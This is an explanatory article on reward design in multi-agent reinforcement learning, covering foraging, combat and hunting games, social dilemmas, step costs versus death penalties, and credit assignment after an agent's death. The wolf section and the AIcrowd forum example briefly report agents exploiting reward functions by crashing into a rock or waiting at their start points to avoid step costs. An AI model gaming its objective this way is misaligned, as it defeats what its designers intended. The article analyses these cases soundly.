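# Reward design for cooperation, foraging and predation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

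## Learning agents, their rewards and the games used to study them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At every time step, each agent chooses an action and receives a number, its reward. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, and a learning algorithm changes each agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The algorithm contains no instruction to cooperate, gather food peacefully or attack. The agents' learned behaviour depends heavily on the reward function, and sometimes on terms in it that look minor, such as a penalty for dying or a small penalty for each attack.

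### How one agent learns

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it observes. It may specify one action for each situation or assign a probability to each action. An episode is one run of the environment, from its starting state until the run ends. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes learning as a loop over many episodes in which agents start with random policies, try actions, and shift towards those that bring a higher return.

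The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for less than 0.00003. The discount factor shapes an agent's incentives as much as the rewards do, so even a large penalty has practically no effect if it falls too far in the future.

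Many of the experiments in this field use Q-learning or a descendant of it. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate. The rule that Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives amounts to a weighted average of the old estimate and what the step has just shown:

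$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, $b$ runs over the actions available there, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of each correction. Suppose an agent values the best action next to a food item at 5 and has just moved there without receiving a reward. If its estimate for that move was 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.1 × 0.99 × 5, or about 0.5. Over many repetitions, these corrections spread the value of the food back along the path that leads to it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep learning what other actions bring. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the estimates converge to the right values under mild conditions.

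### Several learners in one world

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state, and a reward function for each agent. The next state and every reward depend on the joint action, meaning the actions of all agents together. In many of the games, each agent sees only part of the state, typically a window around itself.

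An agent's best policy in such a game depends on the policies of the other agents. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best choice against an opponent who mostly plays rock and the worst against one who mostly plays scissors. If the opponent is also learning, the best choice changes as the opponent adapts. An agent that switches to paper gives its opponent a reason to switch to scissors, which beats paper.

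Independent learners each run a single-agent algorithm on their own observations and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. To such an agent, the environment's rules seem to change over time, although only the other agents' policies are changing. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes fixed rules, so it no longer applies. Albrecht and colleagues point out that independent learners also lose information. If an agent plays rock once against scissors (+1) and once against paper (−1), its estimate for rock averages to 0, and it keeps no record that the opponent's choice caused the difference in reward.

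Researchers still use independent learners, partly because a single central learner that picks actions for everyone has to compare joint actions, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each already have 216 joint actions. In a small foraging task with two agents, Albrecht and colleagues found that independent Q-learners and a central learner both reached the best joint policy. The independent learners learned faster because each had 6 actions to explore in a state, while the central learner had 36. Similar results are common enough that independent learning remains a standard baseline, although good results are not guaranteed.

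### The reward terms of the Gather game

The foraging game *Gather* illustrates the reward terms. It is part of MAgent2, a software library for grid worlds with large numbers of agents. The Farama Foundation, an organisation for open-source reinforcement learning tools, maintains the library, which descends from *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), a platform built to hold up to a million agents. According to the foundation's *Gather* page, the default game has 495 agents on a map of 200 by 200 squares and lasts up to 500 time steps. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. In each step it can do nothing, move to one of 28 nearby squares or attack one of four. An agent must attack a food item five times to absorb it, while a single attack kills another agent.

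| Event | Default reward | Kind of term |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a food item | +5 | reward for the task |
| Each attack on food | +0.5 | reward shaping |
| Each attack, on anything | −0.1 | attack penalty |
| Being killed | −1 | death penalty |
| Every time step | −0.01 | step cost |

The Farama Foundation lists what triggers each reward without giving reasons, but designers use such terms for well-known purposes. The reward of 5 defines the goal, which is hard to reach by accident. An agent that stands next to food and acts at random picks the one attack that hits the food about once in 33 steps, and most of its other actions move it away. The reward of 0.5 helps by rewarding each strike before the meal is complete. Adding reward for progress towards a task that already has its own reward is called reward shaping.

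The attack penalty discourages strikes at empty squares or at neighbours for no gain. It also applies to strikes at food, and since the terms add up, an agent that hits food without finishing it receives 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.39 in that step. The death penalty gives an agent a reason to stay out of reach of others, beyond the food it would miss by dying. The step cost applies to every agent, whatever it does, to make a quick result better than a slow one.

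No term in the table rewards killing. An agent can gain from it only indirectly: it may get the food that its victim would have eaten, and it removes a neighbour that might have killed it first, which would have brought a penalty of 1. Zheng and colleagues stress the competition for food in the original game, where agents choose between eating and killing others to monopolise the food. Gather also has no group bonus, an extra reward for something that several agents achieve together. The hunting game Wolfpack has one, since a capture gives a larger reward when both hunters are close by.

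A user of the library can change four of the five numbers through its settings. The 5 for eating is not among them.

### Individual, team and opposed rewards

In Gather, each agent receives an individual reward, based on its own meals, attacks and death. Under a team reward, all members of a group receive the same reward, based on what the group achieves. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent learning by this shared reward. Rewards are opposed when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If the two rewards always sum to zero, the game is zero-sum.

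The same physical task can be set up as any of these. In the foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, robots have different skill levels, and a group can lift an item only if their combined levels match the item's. If every robot receives +1 whenever any of them collects an item, they all have the same aim. If only the robots that took part are rewarded, each has a reason to reach the easy items before the others but still needs help with the heavy ones. Agents on the same team do not necessarily share a reward. In Battle, another MAgent2 game, two armies of 81 agents fight, but each agent is rewarded for its own performance and not its neighbours', "so coordination is difficult", as the Farama Foundation remarks.

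The type of reward also determines what counts as the best joint policy. With a team reward, all agents rank the possible outcomes alike, and the best joint policy is the one with the highest return. With individual rewards, agents may rank outcomes differently, and the usual substitute for a best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be worse for every agent than others.

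### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which all do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason not to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, state the conditions for two players who each cooperate or defect. Write $R$ for the payoff to each when both cooperate and $P$ when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma if

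1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

Greed and fear here refer to payoff inequalities, not to the agents' feelings. The two games below, with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, differ in which of these inequalities they satisfy. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

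| Game and own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt: cooperate (hunt the stag) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Stag Hunt: defect (hunt a hare) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed (4 > 3) and fear (1 > 0), so defecting gives a higher reward whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The Stag Hunt has fear (1 > 0) but no greed (3 < 4), so a player who trusts the partner to hunt the stag does best to hunt it too. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting the stag gives an average reward of $4p$ and hunting the hare gives $3p + (1-p)$, so the stag is the better choice only when $p$ is above one half.

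No single action in a game like Gather amounts to cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues apply the terms "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rival, and count policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. They then play trained policies of both kinds against each other and enter the average returns in the four cells of a payoff table. If these returns satisfy the social dilemma inequalities, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. They acknowledge that the table leaves out how hard each policy was to learn.

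### Measuring what a group does

Returns alone describe such groups badly. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained independent learners to collect apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow in a patch picked bare. An agent could also remove another from the game for 25 steps by tagging it with a beam. As the agents got better at harvesting, they emptied the field. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training, when they acted at random. To track such changes, the researchers defined four measures for $N$ agents over an episode of $T$ steps, where $R^i$ is the undiscounted return of agent $i$ and each measure is an average over episodes.

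Efficiency is the total of all returns per time step, $U = \sum_i R^i / T$. (In words they call it an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps, which matters to anyone comparing figures.)

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

It is 1 when all returns are equal and $1/N$ when one agent receives all the reward. The formula suits a game whose only rewards are apples. In games such as Gather, penalties can make returns negative, so the total in the denominator may be zero or negative, which makes the result meaningless.

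Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It is near 500 when agents harvest steadily over 1,000 steps, and much lower when they strip the field early.

Peace is the average number of agents not serving a time-out at each step. With twelve agents and no tagging, it is 12. Each tag causes a 25-step time-out, which lowers peace by 25/1,000, or 0.025, in a 1,000-step episode.

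### Bad optimum or failure of learning

A group of agents may learn behaviour its designers did not want for either of two reasons. The first is a bad optimum, where the unwanted behaviour is the best policy under the reward function, and better learning only makes the group more certain to adopt it. The second is a failure of learning, where the reward function favours the intended behaviour but the agents do not find it. A different algorithm or more exploration may fix this without any change to the rewards.

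In the Prisoner's Dilemma, individual rewards lead agents to a bad outcome. Two perfect learners, each maximising its own payoff in a single round, receive 1 each.

Learners can miss the best outcome of the Stag Hunt, in which both hunt the stag and get 4 each. Albrecht and colleagues explain how, using a version in which two hare hunters get 2 each. Early in training, both agents act more or less at random. Against a partner who picks either animal with equal chance, hunting the stag brings 2 on average and hunting the hare 2.5. Both agents therefore drift towards the hare, which makes the stag an even worse choice for each of them, and they can settle there. In the version used by Leibo and colleagues, the best outcome is the same, but two hare hunters get only 1 each. Stag and hare then both average 2 against a random partner, so there is no initial push towards the hare.

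One can tell the two kinds of failure apart by computing what the intended behaviour would have earned under the reward function as written. With a team reward, the learning failed if the intended behaviour earns more than the learned behaviour. The same test misleads with individual rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors only 1 each, but agents that learn to defect have not failed to learn. For individual rewards, the comparison has to change one agent's policy at a time and hold the others fixed. A cooperator who switches to defection while the other still cooperates raises its reward from 3 to 4. Falling returns, like those of the apple harvesters, therefore do not prove that the agents learned badly.

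## Step costs and death penalties

A step cost and a death penalty can work against each other. An agent that dies early receives the death penalty once but avoids the remaining step costs. When the agent has little else to gain, dying early may bring the higher return.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent pays a step cost $c$ in every step and can leave at once for a price $D$, the death penalty. If it stays, $n$ steps remain, in which it can expect other rewards worth $F$. Leaving brings $-D$ and staying brings $F - cn$, so leaving is better when

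$$cn > D + F$$

An agent with no reward left to earn ($F = 0$) breaks even at $n = D/c$ steps, when its total step cost equals the death penalty. With a step cost of $c = 0.01$ and a death penalty of $D = 0.5$, that is 50 steps. Any food still within reach raises the break-even point, and a meal worth 5 adds 500 steps.

Discounting shrinks the costs that lie far ahead. The step costs still to come then add up to

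$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

However long the episode, this sum stays below $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 step costs for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. If the death penalty is at least that large, an agent that can earn no reward does better to stay, even in an endless game. If the penalty is smaller than the sum, leaving at once also beats leaving later, because the step cost exceeds what the agent gains by postponing the penalty for a step. The discount factor is usually a setting of the learning algorithm, not the game, so the same reward function can make an early death the best policy for one learner and a poor one for another.

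A constant step cost has no effect on the best policy if every episode lasts equally long and no agent can leave early, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The step cost may still affect learning. If a Q-learner's estimates all start at 0, each penalized step pushes the estimate for the action just tried below those for untried actions, so the agent tries a different action next time.

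A step cost changes the best policy only if an agent's behaviour affects how many steps it is charged for. Step costs are meant for games that end when the task is done. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) describes one such game, Collaborative Push Block, in which three agents push five blocks into a goal area. Each block earns the whole group a reward of 1, 2 or 3, depending on its size, and each time step subtracts 0.0025. The episode ends when all the blocks are in or after 1,000 steps. No agent can leave, so the agents can reduce the total penalty only by finishing early. Over a full episode the penalty adds up to 2.5, somewhat less than the reward for one large block.

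Agents may also find a place where the step cost does not apply. In a forum post titled *rewards function calculation bug*, a participant in an AIcrowd competition reported that agents received no penalty until they entered the map, so they could avoid the step cost by waiting at their starting points. The organisers had noticed this while training their own agents, and suggested that participants add a penalty for waiting.

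### A grid world with a good and a bad exit

The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010) uses a small example to show how an agent's best policy changes with the step cost. The board is four squares wide and three high, with an obstacle on one square. Two squares end the episode: the top right corner, worth +1, and the square just below it, worth −1. The agent starts at the bottom left. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to the left or right of that direction with probability 0.1 each. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. There is no discounting, and all other squares carry the same reward.

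| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | go to the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest route to the +1, at the risk of slipping into the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | take no risk at all, however long this takes |
| above 0 | stay away from both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. At −0.04, the chapter's standard setting, an agent just left of the bottom-right corner takes the long way round to the +1 instead of the shortcut past the −1.

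The square to the left of the bad exit shows where the top row of the table comes from. If moves never went wrong, the agent could reach the −1 in one step or the +1 in two. The extra step would gain it 2, so it should head for the bad exit only if a step costs more than 2. Slips make the route to the good exit longer and sometimes end it in the −1 anyway, which lowers the threshold. (Solving the chapter's equations for all the squares puts the switch at about −1.65, slightly beyond the printed −1.6284.)

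The step cost has to exceed the whole prize here only because the good exit is so near. If the good exit is 100 steps away and the bad exit is one step away, again with no slips, a step cost just above 0.02 is enough to make the bad exit the best choice.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

In 2021 a game with much the same structure went viral on the Chinese internet. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, summarises an article about it by the outlet Xinzhiyuan. A wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers saw that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. The wolves had learned to run into a rock instead, which killed them and so stopped the time penalty.

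Many users of the social network Weibo saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the wolves to temporary workers and the crash to *tangping*, or "lying flat", a fashionable word for refusing to work overtime or compete.

The wolf lost as much reward in ten seconds without a catch as it did by crashing. Suppose a chase takes 30 seconds whether or not it succeeds, and succeeds with probability $p$. Its expected reward is then $10p - 3$. An immediate crash gives −1, so the chase is better only if $p$ is above 0.2. A 60-second chase is better only if $p$ is above 0.5. If a chase takes more than 110 seconds, an immediate crash is better even when the chase is certain to succeed.

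A wolf that can crash at any moment can decide each second whether to keep chasing, without committing to the full 30 seconds. Another second of chasing reduces its reward by 0.1, and a catch in that second gives 11 more reward than a crash. It should therefore keep chasing if the chance of a catch in the next second is above 0.1/11, or about 0.9 per cent. A competent wolf close to a sheep will easily exceed this threshold, but a wolf that still moves more or less at random may not.

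Sdust, one of the designers, replied in a video that the main problem was too little training. With more iterations the wolf improved and eventually learned to catch the sheep. ChinAI mentions no change to the rewards. If they stayed the same, the wolf had failed to learn the best policy, and its earlier behaviour was not the optimum of the reward function. A wolf that catches a sheep within 20 seconds earns at least 8, so the rewards already favoured hunting.

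The rewards did make the failure more likely. For a wolf that could not yet hunt, crashing was the better option. Crashing also made hunting hard to learn, because a wolf that hits a rock after two seconds gains almost no experience of hunting and depends on occasional random actions to discover what a catch is worth. The popular reading, that the wolf gives up because effort goes unrewarded, describes only the half-trained wolf, since the game does reward a wolf that can hunt.

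### Gather and Battle

The same arithmetic applies to the two MAgent2 games. An agent in Gather loses 0.01 per step and 1 for dying. In Battle, a game between two armies, an agent loses 0.005 per step and only 0.1 for dying, according to the Farama Foundation's *Battle* page. The table gives the number of remaining steps above which an agent that expects no other rewards loses less by dying than by surviving.

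| Discount factor | Gather (500 steps) | Battle (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 20 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 21 |
| 0.99 | never | 22 |
| 0.9 | never | never |

The "never" for Gather at a discount factor of 0.99 holds by a narrow margin. Discounted future step costs can total at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the death penalty, and over 500 steps they total 0.993. Doubling the step cost to make the agents hurry, while leaving the death penalty unchanged, would make an early death the better choice for an agent with no food in reach and more than about 70 steps left.

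Battle has far less margin. Without discounting, an agent that survives all 1,000 steps loses 5 in step penalties, as much as it earns by killing one opponent. At the start of the game, an agent that can expect less than about one kill would therefore get a higher return by dying at once. Discounting makes the incentive to die much smaller. With a discount factor of 0.99, dying avoids at most 0.5 in step penalties and incurs a death penalty of 0.1, for a net gain of at most 0.4. Four hits on opponents in the near future would cancel that gain, since each earns 0.2 for the hit minus 0.1 for attacking.

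These figures come from arithmetic, not observed behaviour, and rest on the assumption that a dead agent stops receiving the step penalty. The Farama Foundation describes Gather's step reward as "added unconditionally" and does not mention dead agents. If they kept receiving the penalty until the end, it would be the same for every agent and would not affect the comparison. Agents also cannot choose to die in either game. An agent dies only if another agent attacks it, and in Battle this takes more than one attack by opponents. The benefit of dying early would therefore show up more as carelessness than as suicide, because agents would have no reason to stay out of reach.

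### Rewards for staying alive

Some designers give agents a positive reward for every step they survive, instead of a step cost. Maxim Lapan does this in a game of tigers and deer built on the original MAgent, described in *Collaboration by the tigers*, a section of his book *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (Packt). To make the tigers' task harder and encourage them to work together, he takes one of MAgent's ready-made configurations and adds a reward of 0.1 per step for both species.

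A reward of 0.1 for each step survived discourages a deer from dying, much as a death penalty would. At a discount factor of 0.99, a long life is worth up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and a deer that dies early loses most of that. The loss shrinks as the episode nears its end, whereas an explicit penalty stays the same until the last step. A tiger receives the same 0.1 whether it hunts or stands still, so the reward doesn't affect that choice unless hunting changes how long the tiger lives.

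The software package hisss, for the snake game Battlesnake, by default gives a reward of 0.02 for each step a snake survives and a penalty of 0.25 for dying. The penalty equals the reward for fewer than 13 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the survival rewards over a long life can add up to 2, so a snake that dies early loses more from missing them than from the penalty. In the cooperative version of the reward function, all players receive the penalty when any snake dies, so each also has a reason to avoid killing the others.

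Rewarding an agent for surviving each step gives it a reason to put off whatever ends the episode, including success. In Russell and Norvig's grid world, any positive reward per step makes avoiding both exits the best policy, because without discounting, staying forever earns an infinite total. With discounting, staying forever earns at most $r/(1-\gamma)$, where $r$ is the reward per step, so a large enough exit reward can still make leaving the better choice. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 0.1 per step, the exit reward would have to exceed 10.

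### Foragers that spread out

Abmarl is a software library for simulations with learning agents. Its *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior* describes foragers that trained for two million episodes to collect resources scattered over a map. Each forager could see up to three squares away and move one square per step. It received a reward for every resource it collected, a small penalty for trying to move off the map and an even smaller penalty for every time step. All foragers used the same policy.

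A lone forager learned to go to the nearest resource it could see. When it saw none, it followed the edge of the map clockwise, with occasional random moves towards the middle. Groups of foragers learned to spread out until they could no longer see one another, and two that came too close moved apart in opposite directions. When a resource came into view, they went straight for it, sometimes several at once. The rewards do not depend on the distance between foragers.

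Abmarl attributes the foragers' cooperation to the step cost. The sooner the group clears the map, the smaller each forager's total step penalty, so every forager benefits when any of them collects a resource. The foragers also all train one policy, which supposedly gives them no incentive to compete.

The mechanism is sound within limits, but there is little evidence for it. Foragers that spread out also find more food for themselves, with or without a step cost, and discounting already favours quick collection. A shared policy does not remove competition if each forager is rewarded for its own finds, because training still strengthens whatever raises that individual reward, including reaching a resource before a neighbour. Several foragers may head for the same resource because it does not matter which of them gets it, as Abmarl suggests, but they would also do so if they were competing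 for it. A run without the step cost could separate these explanations, but Abmarl reports none.

### Heavy death penalties and useful risks

The obvious protection against agents that die too readily is a larger death penalty, which has a price of its own. Suppose an agent can try for a gain $g$, such as a meal near a dangerous neighbour, and dies in the attempt with probability $q$. Write $V$ for the return it can expect from the rest of the episode if it survives. The attempt brings $(1-q)(g+V) - qD$ on average, and staying away brings $V$. The attempt is worth making when

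$$q < \frac{g}{g + D + V}$$

With no death penalty, an agent that is offered a meal worth 5 and can expect another 5 later should accept any risk of dying below 50 per cent. Gather's default penalty of 1 lowers this threshold only to 45 per cent, because the agent's main loss from dying is the later food. A penalty of 10 lowers it to 25 per cent and a penalty of 100 to 4.5 per cent, so with a penalty of 100 the agent should leave the food alone even if the risk of dying is only one in twenty.

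At the other extreme, the designers of one Abmarl run added hunters that could kill a forager from two squares away, and they list no penalty for a forager's death. In one recorded episode, a forager fleeing one hunter came upon a resource in the path of another. It could have escaped to the side, but it took the resource and died. A single episode proves little about the policy, but the choice is consistent with rewards under which a forager that dies loses only the food it would have eaten later.

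In the grid world, one can calculate exactly how caution grows with the penalty. An agent in the bottom right corner stands directly below the −1 exit. The quick way out is to move left, but one time in nine the agent slips into the exit instead. The safe way is to keep pushing down against the wall until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average. With an exit worth −1, the safe way is better only if the step cost is below about 0.022, which matches the chapter's step reward of −0.0221. With an exit worth −10, the limit rises to about 0.12, so at the chapter's standard step cost of 0.04 the agent would switch from the quick way to the safe one.

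The points above concern the best policy. A heavy death penalty can do more harm during learning, for the same reason that the wolf did not hunt. Agents that still act at random die often near a danger, and a large penalty for each death quickly lowers their value estimates for everything nearby. They then stay away and never collect the experience that would have taught them to handle the danger. Offering a larger reward for facing the danger doesn't help once they have stopped going there.

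### Credit after death

In some tasks the best policy for a group requires one member to die. A team reward should allow for this, since all members share one aim, but the learner stops recording an agent's observations and rewards once that agent leaves the game. If the group earns a reward ten steps later, it never enters the dead agent's return. Cohen and colleagues at Unity call this the posthumous credit assignment problem.

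In the game Dungeon Escape, five agents share a reward of 1 if at least one of them leaves through a locked door. A green dragon holds the key and walks slowly towards a portal. If it reaches the portal, the episode ends and the group earns nothing. An agent can kill the dragon by running into it, which removes both of them from the game and leaves the key behind for the others. Two pink dragons try to eat the nearest agent, so some agents may have to distract them from the one carrying the key.

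Suppose, for illustration, that the group's expected return is 0.5 before the collision and 0.8 after it, when four agents remain and the key is on the floor. An ordinary single-agent learner counts everything after its own removal as 0, so the collision registers as a loss of 0.5 and the learner becomes less likely to repeat it. If it counted the group's expected return after the collision, discounted by 0.99, the collision would be worth 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79, a gain of about 0.29.

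Cohen and colleagues' results with PPO, a widely used single-agent algorithm, fit this account. The agents picked up the key and used it when they saw it, but they did not learn to kill the green dragon. They solved the task about half the time, when one of them ran into the dragon by accident. Their average reward fell during training because they were learning to avoid the dragon.

The game had no death penalty, but cutting off each PPO agent's return at its death has a similar effect, because the agent is then rewarded only for what the group achieves while it is alive. An agent gains most if a teammate runs into the dragon and the agent itself survives to see the door open. If every agent waits for another to do it, nobody escapes. The PPO agents failed to learn the best policy for the team reward as written, but avoiding the dragon may well have been right for the shortened return that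 each of them was actually maximising.

The standard remedy is an absorbing state, a placeholder that a dead agent occupies until the episode ends for everyone. The agent's actions no longer have any effect, but it still receives the team reward, so the value of a later success can spread back to the action that killed it. Cohen and colleagues object that the network that estimates the group's return needs an input for every agent that might ever exist, and that the program has to store and transmit data for dead agents. The same placeholder can also precede either success or failure, which makes its value hard to learn.

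They isolated part of the problem in a toy task. A network had to estimate the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with 0 filling any empty places. The more places could be empty, the more training the network needed. A network with self-attention, which accepts any number of inputs and weighs them against one another, received only the actual numbers and learned much faster.

Their method, MA-POCA (Multi-Agent POsthumous Credit Assignment), applies the same idea to teams. Each agent acts on its own observations. During training, a central network estimates the group's return from the observations of the agents that are still active. When an agent dies, the target for its last action includes this estimate for the survivors, so no placeholder is needed. To isolate one agent's contribution, a second network estimates the group's expected return given the teammates' actions,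 averaging over the agent's own action. The action becomes more likely if the target is above this baseline and less likely if it is below, so an agent that frees the key by dying gets credit for it.

The researchers compared MA-POCA with PPO and with COMA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of baseline and in these tests relied on absorbing states. They trained each method ten times per game. In Dungeon Escape, MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA, and its results varied less between runs. COMA also reached the best policy eventually, so absorbing states solve the credit problem, but slowly. In two games without deaths or new arrivals, one of them Collaborative Push Block, MA-POCA was only slightly ahead. This suggests most of its advantage comes from how it handles a changing number of agents.

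Their fourth game, Baton Pass, uses a step cost again. An agent has to collect an orb and press a button, which creates a new orb and a new agent. Only the newest agent can collect the next orb, and the older ones get in the way. Each orb brings the group a reward of 1, up to 20 orbs. An agent that has done its part can leave through an exit zone without penalty. To encourage this, the game penalizes agents 0.000125 per step for every agent present.

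By the break-even rule, that step cost is too small to make leaving worthwhile for a learner whose return stops when it leaves. Even with 20 agents on the field, it is only 0.0025 per step, so one more orb makes up for 400 steps of waiting, and such a learner would do better to stay and block the way. A learner that receives credit for what happens after it leaves still benefits from later orbs, so it loses no reward by leaving, slightly reduces the total step cost and clears the path for the next agent. MA-POCA gives its agents that credit, and it clearly outperformed both other methods in this game, while PPO settled on a poorer policy.

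## Penalties for failed attacks in group hunting

In some hunting games, two hunters must attack the same prey in the same time step to catch it. A designer may penalize attacking alone so that the hunters learn to wait for each other. They may instead learn never to attack, although a joint attack would earn them far more than doing nothing. As with heavy death penalties, the problem arises during learning, because a hunter first estimates the value of attacking while its partner still acts more or less at random.

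### When attacking looks worse than holding back

Suppose two hunters stand next to a prey and share a team reward. If both attack, the team earns $r$. If only one attacks, the team loses $p$. If neither attacks, the team gets nothing. When the partner attacks with probability $q$, the hunter's two options bring on average

$$\text{attack: } qr - (1-q)p \qquad\qquad \text{hold back: } -qp$$

A hunter that holds back still loses $p$ whenever its partner attacks alone, because the whole team pays the penalty. Attacking looks worse if $qr - (1-q)p < -qp$, which rearranges to

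$$r < p\left(\frac{1}{q} - 2\right)$$

If the penalty applies only to the lone attacker, holding back gives a reward of 0, and the 2 in the formula becomes a 1. The table shows how large the penalty must be before attacking looks worse than holding back.

| Partner attacks with probability | Whole team pays | Only the lone attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | never | $p$ above $r$ |
| 1/3 | $p$ above $r$ | $p$ above $r/2$ |
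| 1/5 | $p$ above $r/3$ | $p$ above $r/4$ |
| 1/100 | $p$ above $r/98$ | $p$ above $r/99$ |

A partner that picks at random among three actions attacks with probability one third. On a grid, a hunter beside its prey can move in three directions, stay put or attack, so if it picks at random it attacks with probability one fifth. If the partner attacks half the time, attacking and holding back incur the team penalty equally often. The two options then differ only in the reward for a joint catch, so no team penalty can make attacking look worse.

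Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, published the team version of this condition with one extra term:

$$r < p\left(\frac{1}{q} - 2\right) + c$$

In their example, two hunters beside a motionless prey can move left, move right or try to catch it. Any attempt ends the episode, whether it succeeds or not. Moving can keep the episode going, which preserves the return $V$ that the team may still earn later. Their derivation gives $c = \gamma(1/q - 1)V$. At the start of training all estimates are near 0, so $c$ is also near 0 and the simple condition applies. Once the hunters expect a positive later return, $c$ becomes positive and even a smaller penalty can deter them from attacking.

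### How the hunters stop attacking

With a reward of 10 and a team penalty of 4, a hunter whose partner attacks one time in five receives −1.2 on average if it attacks and −0.8 if it holds back. The difference is small, but both hunters learn from it and attack a little less. When each attacks only one time in ten, the averages are −2.6 for attacking and −0.4 for holding back. Late in training, a typical learner takes a random action in 5 per cent of steps. If a hunter attacks only through these random actions, its probability of attacking, $q$, is 0.01, and its partner receives −3.86 on average if it attacks and −0.04 if it holds back.

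The hunters also have fewer of the joint attacks that could correct what they have learned. Two adjacent hunters that act at random attack together once every 25 steps on average. When each attacks with probability $q = 0.01$, they do so once every 10,000 steps, and nearly every attack by either hunter is penalized.

Relative overgeneralization occurs when agents learn to avoid a good joint action because it scores badly while their partners still act at random. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) takes the term from a 2006 paper by Panait, Luke and Wiegand on coevolutionary search. Claus and Boutilier had described the problem in 1998 with a two-player "penalty game". The players earn most if they coordinate on one of two risky combinations, are penalized if they mix the two, and get a modest payoff if both play safe. The drift towards the hare in the Stag Hunt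 is a milder case of the same problem.

### Why joint training is not enough

The same problem also affects VDN (value decomposition networks), which trains all agents together on the team reward and represents the team's value as a sum with one term per agent. After training, each agent can act alone by picking the action that maximises its own term. No such sum fits the hunt exactly. In a sum, the values of "both attack" and "neither attacks" must add up to the same total as the values of the two lone attacks, but in the hunt the first total is $r$ and the second is $-2p$. The best-fitting sum ranks each hunter's actions by their average value over the partner's behaviour, so the condition above applies to VDN too.

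QMIX, a widely used successor, combines the agents' terms more flexibly but requires that the team's value never fall when one agent's term rises. In any given situation, it therefore has to rank attacking and holding back in the same order whatever the partner does, but in the hunt the right order depends on the partner's action.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the error in a small matrix game. Two agents have three actions each. They earn 8 if both pick the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. When partners explored at random throughout, QMIX's estimate for the best joint action was −7.76, close to the average of −8 across the five outcomes in which at least one agent picks the first action.

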